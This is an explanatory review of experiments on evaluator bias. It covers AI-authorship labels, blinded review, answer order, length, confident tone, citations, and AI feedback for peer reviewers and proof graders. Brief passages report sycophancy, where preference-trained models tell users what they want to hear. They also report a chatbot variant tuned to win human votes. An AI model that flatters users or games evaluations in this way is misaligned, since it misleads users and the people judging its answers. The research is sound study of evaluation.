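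The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 under the human name and 4.52 under the AI's, a difference of 4 percent. The 95 percent interval, calculated from the published group sizes and standard deviations, runs from the AI's name having lowered ratings by about 0.64 points to its having raised them by about 0.24. The 6.2 percent penalty in the larger set of experiments, equal to 0.29 points here, is well inside that range, so the study doesn't contradict those experiments. It is also compatible with no penalty. Stories with no stated author scored lowest, at 4.37, which is hard to explain as a reaction to AI.

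People typically estimated that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was credited to a human and 6 minutes when it was credited to the AI. People who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more, though enjoying a story may lead readers to assume the author worked hard on it.

Participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label, but those with a high opinion were not. The average effect of a label can therefore be small even when its effect on some evaluators is larger.

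In *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026), Haverals and Martin of Princeton University used pairs of texts instead of single stories. *Exercises in Style* (1947), by the French writer Raymond Queneau, tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in 30 of the same styles. They then asked 556 people and 13 AI models whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's better matched each style.

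| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The researchers measure the bias as the gap between results with swapped and correct labels, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for AI models. Compared with no labels, correct labels lowered people's preference for GPT-4's versions by 7.5 points, and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions without labels but showed no clear preference with correct labels.

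Some of the human evaluators' bias may be respect for Queneau, because the human label gave his name and the other was "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but they tested only AI models in that version. It is therefore unknown how much neutral labels affect people in this task.

### AI labels on messages, research and code

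People who judge evidence usually care about different things from people who read for pleasure. A reader may reasonably value a poem because someone meant it. If authenticity drives the penalty for a stated AI author, the penalty should be smaller for a table of trial results than for a poem.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of writing. The researchers asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as apology letters, encyclopedia entries and policy reports, and to rate each text's supposed author. They then told the readers what percentage of each text AI had written or edited, and asked for new ratings. Readers generally trusted the authors less and thought them less competent, especially for social and personal writing. Those who knew more about AI changed their ratings less. Since everyone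 rated each author twice, some may have lowered their scores because they thought the researchers expected it. Because people rated the authors, the results also don't show whether readers would think a report was less accurate.

The penalty extends to ordinary workplace writing. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, had 547 people read a work email or social media post in favour of remote work. They then told each reader that the sender had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had let AI write it without any oversight. Readers found the messages less trustworthy and less authentic when AI was involved, and were less willing to rely on the information. They also thought it was important for senders to disclose AI use, although they penalised those who did. But readers who were told that AI wrote the message "without any oversight" had a reasonable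 ground for doubt, because this meant nobody had checked it.

For research papers, the evidence is thinner and more mixed. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. The closest studies they cite have differing results. Akpinar and colleagues had machine-learning experts rate abstracts written by people, written by AI, or edited by AI. Experts who knew which was which rated all three types higher than those who had to guess did, and most often chose the AI-edited version. Hazra and colleagues found that AI authorship did not affect decisions to accept abstracts. In real peer review, Sharma and colleagues found that reviewers rated weak papers lower if they contained detectable AI text, but did not do this for strong papers. This result doesn't isolate the effect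 of suspecting AI, because papers with AI text may also differ in quality.

Leysen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers rate a paper differently when only the statement of how its authors used AI changes. Six AI reviewers rated versions of 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on a scale from 0 to 10. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, code or research had no significant effect. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six did so when told that AI had done everything.

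The agent statement lowered average ratings by less than half a point, but a small penalty can push a paper near the cut-off below it. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4 percent of papers, these penalties caused the AI reviewers to reject 8 to 18 percent of the papers they would otherwise have accepted. These results don't show how people would react. In the Queneau study, AI models reacted to labels about two and a half times as strongly as people did.

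Programmers say they would treat AI-written code differently, but the best available figures exaggerate the effect of authorship. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked 239 people with code review experience how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automated tests. The table gives the share who were likely or very likely to accept.

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
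|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code with the same behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Faster performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Everyone answered the question about human-written changes first, so when they reached the question about AI, they could see that the researchers were interested in the difference. The second question also differed slightly because it asked specifically about additional *human* explanation. The researchers therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. The answers are also predictions about imaginary changes, and people may act differently with real code.

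Two studies are sometimes relevant to claims about prejudice, but neither tests the effect of an AI label, because the evaluators didn't know the source of the work. In METR's study, maintainers turned down many AI-written changes, but a label can't have caused those rejections. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, report that human markers gave physics essays an average of 66.2 when people had written them and 66.4 when AI had. These averages can't show that people are fair to work they know is AI-made.

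It doesn't show that the essays were equally good either. The five markers hardly agreed on which essays were better, with an intraclass correlation of 0.035 for a single marker. If markers give most essays a mark in the 60s regardless of quality, the averages for two groups will be close even if one group is better.

The experiments suggest that an AI penalty is likely when readers care about the person behind the text. They don't justify applying the 6.2 percent penalty measured for fiction to a proof, a systematic review or a court report. Readers may penalize AI in those documents too, since they still penalized it in stories when asked to judge objective quality. But that result comes from fiction, and the few studies of research abstracts found no clear penalty.

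### Whether the source is legitimate information

An evaluator could object that taking the source into account isn't bias. If an AI system is known to invent citations more often than human authors do, ignoring that would be foolish. The objection has some merit, because few evaluators can check everything.

Suppose 10 percent of human-made reports and 30 percent of AI-made reports contain a serious error. A reviewer checks each report and never mistakes a sound one for a flawed one. The table shows the chance that a report is flawed if she finds nothing wrong.

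| | Human-made | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10% | 30% |
| After a quick check that catches 60% of errors | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| After a thorough check that catches 95% of errors | 0.6% | 2.1% |

After a quick check, she still has good reason to be more worried about the AI-made report. To be as confident in it as in the human-made one, she would need a check that catches about 90 percent of errors instead of 60. A higher error rate justifies spending more time checking AI-made work. The source matters less as the check becomes more complete, and once she has verified everything that matters, knowing the source gives her no further evidence about whether the report is correct.

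Marking the AI-made report down *after* verifying it would penalise it for errors it doesn't contain. Evaluators can judge qualities such as clarity from the text itself, so it would also make no sense to lower those scores because the source often makes factual errors. Leysen and colleagues make a similar point about peer review, arguing that doubts about AI should lead reviewers to examine the evidence, code and data. They ask whether a paper should get a lower rating because a master's student collected the data instead of a professor.

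The programmers' answers partly fit this argument. The gap was largest for reorganised code that supposedly behaves as before, which automated tests may not fully confirm. And the survey question was about accepting changes *without further explanation*, so a lower figure for AI may mean that reviewers would ask more questions, which a higher error rate would justify. However, the programmers were also less willing to accept AI-written documentation, where errors are often easier to see.

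Thorough checking may take more effort than the work is worth. A volunteer maintainer with an hour to spare can't be expected to spend it proving that a stranger's code is safe. If she can't rule out an error, the remaining risk is a fair reason to reject the change or ask for more evidence. She can also fairly reject it for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as having nobody to maintain the code. But she should then record the decision as "not verified" or "nobody to maintain it". If she gave the code a low score for quality instead, the author and anyone who later used the score would wrongly conclude that she had found the code to be poor.

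Another difficulty is knowing which error rate applies. "Made with AI" can mean anything from a grammar check to a paper that nobody read before submission. In 61 of the 160 ICLR statements that Leysen and colleagues read, authors reported using AI only for writing and similar tasks, while in 24 they reported that AI had done research work largely on its own. An error rate measured on the second kind of paper is a poor guide to the first. The rate may also be out of date, since a newer AI system could make fewer errors than the human authors it is compared with.

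Penalties also make the label less informative. If disclosing AI use lowers scores, authors have a reason not to disclose it, and those who do may be unusually honest or careful. Leysen and colleagues cite He and Bu's estimate that, in journals in early 2025, papers with statistical signs of AI use outnumbered those that disclosed it by about 40 to one. At that ratio, a reviewer suspicious only of labelled papers would miss most of the AI-assisted ones.

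The same reasoning applies to human authors. Vernon Smith's record is some evidence that his next paper will be good, and a reader with five minutes can reasonably use it to choose what to read. But Huber's reviewers had the whole paper and were asked to judge it. If they rejected it more often under Inoua's name because they expected mistakes, they should have been able to point to mistakes in the text.

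### What blinding removes and how it leaks

In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. This removes the direct effect of a famous name or institution. It doesn't make reviewers more accurate at judging the content, and it hides information that could help them decide what to check most carefully.

ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018, and *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) analysed 5,027 submissions from before and after the change. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly once their names were hidden, which is consistent with the WSDM experiment. Papers rejected before the change also had more citations than those rejected after it. The researchers think reviewers became better at identifying poor papers. But unlike WSDM, ICLR didn't assign papers to the two systems at random, so changes in the field, the reviewers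 or the submissions could also explain the differences.

Blinding works only if reviewers can't work out who wrote the paper. Many authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before or during review, and a reviewer can find it by searching for the title. Others reveal their identity by citing their own earlier work or using a distinctive method or dataset. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) found that 74 to 90 percent of reviews at three software conferences contained no correct guess about who wrote the paper.

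Blinding removes only part of the bias if some reviewers still recognise the author. Suppose a famous name raises the chance of acceptance from 25 to 35 percent, and a fifth of the blinded reviewers recognise the author. The average chance is then 27 percent, so blinding has removed four-fifths of the advantage. If some reviewers in WSDM's blinded group recognised the authors, the experiment underestimated the effect of names. When reviewers guess wrong, an unknown author may gain or lose from someone else's reputation.

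Evaluators still form a view about the source when an AI label is removed. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers who weren't told who wrote the story thought it had taken about 75 minutes to write. This was about half the estimate from readers told that a person wrote it, but about 12 times the estimate from those told that an AI did, so many of the uninformed readers probably assumed a human author. Unlabelled work may therefore benefit from that assumption in a batch where only some authors disclose AI use.

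Style can also make evaluators suspect AI when there is no label, and some maintainers close code changes because they look AI-made. Yeadon and colleagues, who weren't testing a label, found that AI graders gave lower marks to AI-written essays under nearly all conditions, while human markers showed no such difference. Hiding the source can't prevent a reaction to the writing itself, and rewriting the text to disguise its style would change the content evaluators are supposed to judge.

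From 2027, every ICLR submission must include a section on how its authors used AI. Reviewers can read that section but can't see the authors' names. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could still require such a statement but withhold it from AI reviewers. Human reviewers could score the content before seeing the statement, which could then prompt further checks without affecting the first score.

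## Experiments that change only the presentation

Evaluators may react to how an answer is presented as well as to its stated author. The evidence of bias is clearest for the order of answers, because swapping them leaves their content unchanged. The evidence for length and tone comes mostly from correlations in large collections of votes.

### Order on the screen

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in several languages, repeated a random 10 percent of its pairwise comparisons with the two answers swapped. People gave the same verdict more than 90 percent of the time on average. Someone who always picked the first answer would have reversed every verdict, so order decided fewer than one verdict in ten. Some of the reversals were probably occasion noise rather than an effect of order. But if the same people judged the repeats soon afterwards, some may have remembered their first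 choice and repeated it.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a collection of human judgements for training chatbots, found a 5.1 percent difference in preference, favouring the second answer. If the votes would otherwise have split evenly, that is about 52.5 percent to 47.5. The paper gives the order of the answers as only one possible cause.

The direction of position bias varies. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-chatbot conversations into such comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left.

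Putting each chatbot on a random side keeps voters' preference for one side from favoring any particular chatbot. If position alone decides one vote in ten, a chatbot that would otherwise win 60 percent of votes still wins 59 percent. The preference adds noise and slightly shrinks the gap between strong and weak chatbots.

Randomising the order of answers can also make people look less biased than they are. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time, while the model grader Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred it over 60 percent of the time. But if the researchers shuffled the pairs after people had judged them, the human figure would be close to 50 percent no matter how strongly people had favoured one position.

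### Earlier items and the form of the question

What evaluators have just read can also affect their verdicts. In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) report a priming effect, in which an earlier task influenced how their raters judged the next one.

Arena's votes show something similar on a larger scale, though the cause is less clear. After a vote, a user can continue the conversation with two new chatbots, which both receive the winning answer as context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, found that Google's Gemini models won less often in these later rounds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. The Gemini models' decline was smaller when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model. In 2026, Arena found that chatbots had an advantage when the chatbot used earlier in the conversation was made by the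 same company.

Users may have grown used to one company's style, which would be a bias. But a chatbot may also write a better answer when it continues from text like its own. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to show everyone the same two final answers and vary only what came before them.

Evaluators' judgments also depend on whether they score answers or choose between two, though the two methods mostly agree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of people's preference for one of two answers and the difference between the answers' helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. When two answers had the same score, people still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. Choosing between two answers can therefore reveal differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. These may be differences in quality, but length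 or layout can also influence the choice more when the answers are about equally good.

A choice between two answers also doesn't show whether either is acceptable. In *PARIKSHA*, evaluators still picked a winner in 53 percent of the comparisons where human annotators had marked both answers as containing invented facts. That may be harmless when ranking chatbots, but it would be a serious problem if an organisation used the winning answer as evidence.

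Evaluators can also see two answers together and score each separately. Hosking and colleagues used this method because earlier research had found that raters agreed most when they saw several outputs at once and gave each an absolute score.

### Confident and complex wording

Hosking and colleagues tested whether confident wording hides errors by giving five AI models hidden instructions about tone. One instruction told the model to answer assertively and persuasively, as if it were very knowledgeable, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain. Two more asked for simple or complex language. One group of online workers scored the answers' overall quality, and a second group marked errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

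The workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the workers thought the cautious answers contained more. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in answers with complex wording, but that wording didn't significantly change how many the workers reported.

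The instructions changed more than the tone. The models refused to answer 24 percent of the time when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5 percent normally. The main analysis left out refusals, but the remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Comparing the workers' verdicts with the researchers' on the same kind of answer partly corrects for this, because it counts the errors workers missed as well as those they reported. However, errors in the assertive answers may have been harder to spot for reasons unrelated to tone. Tone may also have affected the researchers' verdicts, which served as the answer key.

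The study also shows how a general impression can affect a factual judgement. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that the same model had written to a different question. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no less accurate on average, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues think the workers decided early that an answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

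The AI models in this study date from 2023 or earlier, and today's models write far better. A test that keeps the facts fixed would be more convincing. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) uses part of the necessary design. Participants read a human-written scientific finding and an AI system's rewrite of it, without knowing which was which, and said which sounded more confident. The researchers randomised the order and placement of the texts. This measures whether people notice a difference in confidence, but not whether the difference makes them miss errors. Testing that would require true and false claims, each written in a cautious and a confident version.

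Changing how confident an answer sounds can also change what it claims. Weak evidence can support "the drug may reduce pain" without supporting "the drug reduces pain." If an AI system is cautious mainly when it is likely to be wrong, readers are right to trust its confident answers more. Hosking and colleagues' hidden instructions broke this link between confidence and accuracy, because they set the tone regardless of how likely the model was to be right. Developers who reward confident answers in training may do the same.

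### Length and formatting

Most of the evidence on length comes from votes on chatbot answers. Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The model gives each chatbot a strength, β, and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

If the strengths are equal, each chatbot has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A's strength is 0.5 higher, A has a 62 percent chance. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the observed votes.

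These strengths reflect anything that wins votes, including length. In 2024 the organisation behind the ranking, then called LMSYS, therefore introduced "style control". LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features of the answers to the model, which are length, headers, bold text and lists:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. To calculate z for length, LMSYS divides the difference in length by the total length of both answers. An answer of 520 tokens (word fragments) therefore counts as about the same length as one of 500, while one of 40 counts as much longer than one of 20. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale so that the γ values can be compared.

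| Feature | Coefficient (γ) | Chance of beating an equally strong chatbot with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% |

If one chatbot answers a question in 600 tokens and another in 200, the difference divided by the total is 400/800, or 0.5. If this comes to 2 on the common scale, length adds 0.249 × 2, or about 0.5, to the longer answer's log-odds of winning. The chatbot that wrote more would then win 62 percent of such comparisons even if the two were equally strong.

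The method can separate the effect of a chatbot's strength from the effect of length because each chatbot's answers vary in length. If the wordier chatbot wins 62 percent of votes when its answer is three times as long, but half when the lengths match, the model assigns the two chatbots equal strength and attributes the advantage to length.

Style control changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

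The method can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for something that came with the length. In the formatting results, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS included length in the model, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. The coefficient for length might fall in the same way if LMSYS could add a perfect measure of quality.

In a simple hypothetical case, voters choose between a longer answer and a shorter one. They care only about correctness and toss a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. The longer answers explain each step and are correct 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the shorter ones.

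| | Share of comparisons | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer answer is correct | 32% | 32% |
| Only the shorter answer is correct | 12% | 0% |
| Both correct or both wrong | 56% | 28% |
| Total | 100% | 60% |

If longer answers won 60 percent of the votes because they were better, and no voter cared about length, style control would still attribute their advantage to style and give them too little credit for quality. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that step-by-step explanations, for example, might make an answer both longer and better. It planned to address the problem with randomised trials of length and formatting.

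The association has lasted in later votes. LMArena found fairly stable style coefficients between April and July 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) used comparisons that appeared during users' ordinary conversations. It found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67 percent of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. The remaining 13 percent or so were presumably ties.

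Scale AI also found that people preferred answers that took longer to load, even after it controlled for length and formatting. It suspects that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought. But the slower answers may have been more carefully reasoned, so this result has the same weakness as the results on length.

The association also depends on the question. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, found a length coefficient of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for questions that asked for a fact. We'd expect this difference if people want more detail for some questions than for others, and a fixed liking for long answers explains it less well. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default in its search ranking because it had noticed that style had different effects in search.

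### Citations

In the search study, Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes from people comparing two unnamed search chatbots. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, as LMSYS had done, and found that answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209.

The researchers then tested whether citation quality mattered. For about 800 conversations, they used an AI model to split the answers into claims and decide whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

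That conclusion is a little too strong for the evidence. If the AI model wrongly labelled some supporting citations as irrelevant, some of the benefit attributed to irrelevant citations would have come from real support. Both citation counts may also reflect how widely a chatbot searched, which could improve the answer in other ways. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational.

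Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Because the researchers chose the citations, the quality of the chatbot's search can't explain this. But the experiment measured how much people said they trusted an answer, so it doesn't show how many more false claims they would have approved.

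Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They chose whether to check, and people who already doubted an answer probably checked more often, so this result doesn't show that checking reduced excess trust. Ding and colleagues had predicted that checking would go with lower trust, since they treated it as a sign of low trust. Randomly requiring some participants to open the links would test whether checking itself lowers trust.

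Readers can reasonably give some weight to a citation they haven't opened, as they can to a stated author. But people who vote without opening any of the cited pages can't tell which citations hold up, so their votes are a poor measure of how well a chatbot supports its claims.

Voters may have better reasons for preferring certain sources. In the search study, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (coefficient −0.071). Miroyan and colleagues inspected such answers and found two possible reasons. Wikipedia pages were often too broad for the question, and some questions needed more recent information.

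### Agreement with the reader

People may also rate an answer highly because it flatters them or confirms what they already think. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and others, which found that training models on human preferences can lead them to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true, a tendency called sycophancy.

Arena's votes provide indirect evidence about the effect of tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used an AI model to sort chatbots' answers into five categories of tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones, and neutral answers beat negative ones, each 64 percent of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, so voters weren't simply rewarding a positive tone.

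LMArena's examples of the categories suggest one reason. Its example of a very negative answer is a blunt but correct reply to a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. Its example of a negative answer scolds the user for how they worded a puzzle and then gets the puzzle wrong. If many answers in these categories were like the examples, voters may have been responding to correctness as well as tone.

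After LMArena added tone to style control, the tone coefficients ranged from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 was among the chatbots that lost places. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, that this version was customised to optimise for human preference.

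An answer's tone is separate from how much it agrees with the user, since a cheerful answer can still tell users they are wrong. Measuring the effect of agreement therefore requires changing how much the answer agrees. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to produce versions of an answer that differ in this way, for testing preference models, AI systems that predict which answer people will prefer. It prompts an AI model to make an answer more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without overdoing it. A second prompt removes such language, and similar prompts add jargon or vagueness.

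The same method would work with human evaluators. Comparing two rewritten versions, one more agreeable and one less, is better than comparing a rewritten answer with the original, because any side effects of rewriting are more likely to cancel out. The researcher would still need to check that both versions make the same factual claims.

These experiments should also include questions from users who are mistaken. A preference for agreement does little harm when the user is right, because the answer should agree, but it favours a false answer when the user is wrong. This problem especially affects raters who write their own questions, because they are judging whether the chatbot was right to disagree with them.

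### Experts and lay evaluators

Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-paid raters might be less affected by confident wording. Their study can't test this, because the only experts in it were the researchers who supplied the answer key.

Other comparisons between experts and ordinary users don't settle the question either. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 pairs of answers from search chatbots. The experts agreed with the original users 68 percent of the time when ties were left out, but that rate doesn't show which group paid more attention to irrelevant citations. Scale AI's users preferred longer answers even though 89 percent of them had a college degree. But their education didn't make them experts on the questions they asked, and most of the questions were easy.

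Experts may also be swayed by presentation. Researchers reviewing the economics paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua were far more likely to reject it under the name of Inoua, who was unknown, than under Smith's, although they had the full text and the training to judge it.

A direct test would give lay evaluators and experts the same flawed answers in cautious and confident versions. Which group appears more susceptible to confident wording could still depend on how the researcher measures the effect. Suppose confident wording raises the share of flawed answers that lay evaluators approve from 40 to 55 percent, and the share that experts approve from 15 to 25 percent. The increase is smaller for experts in percentage points, but the odds of approving a flawed answer rise by a factor of about 1.8 for lay evaluators and 1.9 for experts. Measured by odds, experts are no less susceptible.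 They are still the safer choice for an organisation, because they would approve 25 of every 100 confidently worded flawed answers, while lay evaluators would approve 55.

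## Experiments that give evaluators AI help or compare them with AI reviewers

Evaluators often see an AI system's opinion of an item before they finish judging it. The opinion may be a list of suspected errors, a proposed rating or a whole review. It can reveal flaws they would have missed, but it can also bias them towards a wrong verdict.

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay near the first value a person sees. A referee who would have given a paper 5 out of 10 may give it 7 if an AI system proposes 8, even though she thinks she has corrected for the system's score being too high. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. An evaluator with this bias may accept false alarms, and may stop looking for other errors once she has dealt with the ones the machine listed.

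### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose two evaluators judge the same 100 reports, 50 of which are sound. Each evaluator judges 80 percent of the reports correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Now suppose an AI system shows both evaluators its verdict on each report before they judge it. Each evaluator accepts the AI's verdict without checking it on a random half of the reports and judges the rest as before.

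| AI system's accuracy | Each evaluator's accuracy | Evaluators agree | Kappa | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 4% |
| 70% | 75% | 73% | 0.46 | 11.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | 0.52 | 8% |
| 90% | 85% | 79% | 0.58 | 4.5% |

In the third row, the AI system is right on 80 reports. On these, each evaluator has a 90 percent chance of being right, because she either copies a correct verdict or judges the report herself with 80 percent accuracy. On the other 20 reports, where the AI system is wrong, her chance is 40 percent. Her overall accuracy is still 80 percent, but she now tends to be wrong on the same reports as her colleague.

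An organisation that measured only agreement would see an improvement in every row, including the row where the AI system made its evaluators less accurate. The second evaluator would also catch fewer of the first one's errors. Without AI help, she is right on 16 of the 20 reports that the first evaluator gets wrong, but with an AI system that is right 80 percent of the time, she is right on only 12. Even an AI system more accurate than either person slightly increases the number of reports that both get wrong.

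Real evaluators choose which advice to follow. Ideally they would follow good advice and reject bad advice, and a researcher can measure how well they do this by randomly showing them correct advice, incorrect advice or none. Suppose their accuracy is 80 percent without advice, 92 percent with correct advice and 55 percent with incorrect advice. If the AI system is right a share *a* of the time, their accuracy with its help is 92*a* + 55(1 − *a*) percent. The help therefore improves their accuracy only if the system is right more than about 68 percent of the time. The trial also needs a realistic share of bad advice, because people who keep seeing bad advice will learn to distrust it.

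### Feedback on reviews at ICLR

The largest trial of AI help for reviewers took place at the 2025 ICLR conference, which received 11,603 submissions. According to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), the organisers randomly chose which reviews would get feedback from an AI system, and more than 20,000 did. The organisers didn't vary whether the feedback was correct. The system looked for common faults in the review itself, such as vague or unprofessional comments. Its feedback appeared about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, and only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see it. Reviewers knew that the feedback came from AI and could ignore it.

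Twenty-seven percent of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser*, a Swiss news report, says that these reviewers adopted over 12,000 suggestions and that their revised reviews were typically 80 words longer than those in the control group. Other experts, who didn't know which reviews had received AI feedback, found the AI-assisted ones clearer and more informative. *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review*, a short summary of the results, reports that authors' replies to reviewers also became 6 percent longer.

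Random assignment makes it fair to compare everyone who was offered feedback with everyone who wasn't. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, point out that the group offered feedback includes reviewers who ignored it, which dilutes the effect. If feedback added 80 words to the reviews of the 27 percent who revised, and had no effect on the other reviews, the average difference between the groups would be only about 22 words. Comparing only the revisers with the control group avoids the dilution but isn't fair, because conscientious reviewers may write longer reviews anyway and be more willing to revise them.

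The results also concern the quality of the written reviews and don't show whether reviewers reached better verdicts on the papers, because nobody knew the correct verdicts. The experts may have preferred some reviews partly for their length, since people who vote on chatbot answers tend to prefer longer ones.

The trial's timing probably limited anchoring. Reviewers had already read the paper and committed to a verdict before the AI system commented, and its comments were mainly about how they had explained that verdict. The position paper *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes that conferences begin with this kind of check on human reviews. It recommends measuring anchoring in later pilots, in which people and AI systems would supervise each other.

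Reviewers who decide for themselves how to use AI may get different results. The editors of the journal *Organization Science* ran 10,389 reviews through an AI detector. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that more than 30 percent of the journal's reviews now involve some AI, and that these reviews are harder to read and focus more on theory and less on data. But the journal didn't assign AI use at random, and rushed or less interested reviewers may be more likely to use it.

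AAAI, another AI conference, showed its reviewers more AI material than ICLR did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers would go forward. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, which removed the most obvious source of anchoring. In a survey afterwards, 13.8 percent of the reviewers and chairs who responded said it had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6 percent said it hadn't. But people aren't always aware of what has influenced them, and AAAI had no control group because every paper received an AI review. Withholding the AI review from a random half of the papers would have shown whether it changed decisions.

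### AI summaries for people grading proofs

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 former mathematics competitors mark 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. After the first several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing graders a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that flagged possible gaps and missing steps. They told the model not to give a verdict. Graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

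To check whether the summaries swayed the graders, the researchers also had o4-mini judge proofs and compared how often it agreed with the graders before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias.

The check could have missed a substantial effect. Suppose graders working alone are right on 95 percent of proofs, o4-mini is right on 85 percent, and their mistakes are independent. The graders and o4-mini will then agree on 81.5 percent of proofs. If the graders start adopting o4-mini's view on a fifth of the proofs, agreement rises to 85.2 percent and the graders' error rate rises from 5 to 7 percent. With 300 proofs before the change and 4,700 after it, the margin of error on the difference in agreement is about 4.5 percentage points. The 3.7-point rise would therefore probably not be statistically significant, even though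 the graders would be making 40 percent more mistakes.

During the project, the researchers also added harder problems when the AI systems did too well, replaced one of the systems, and refined the instructions. If harder problems reduced agreement while the summaries increased it, the two effects could have cancelled out. As a precaution, Dekoninck and colleagues left out the summaries in experiments where an AI judge had selected the proofs. Showing summaries for a random half of all proofs would have tested their effect much better.

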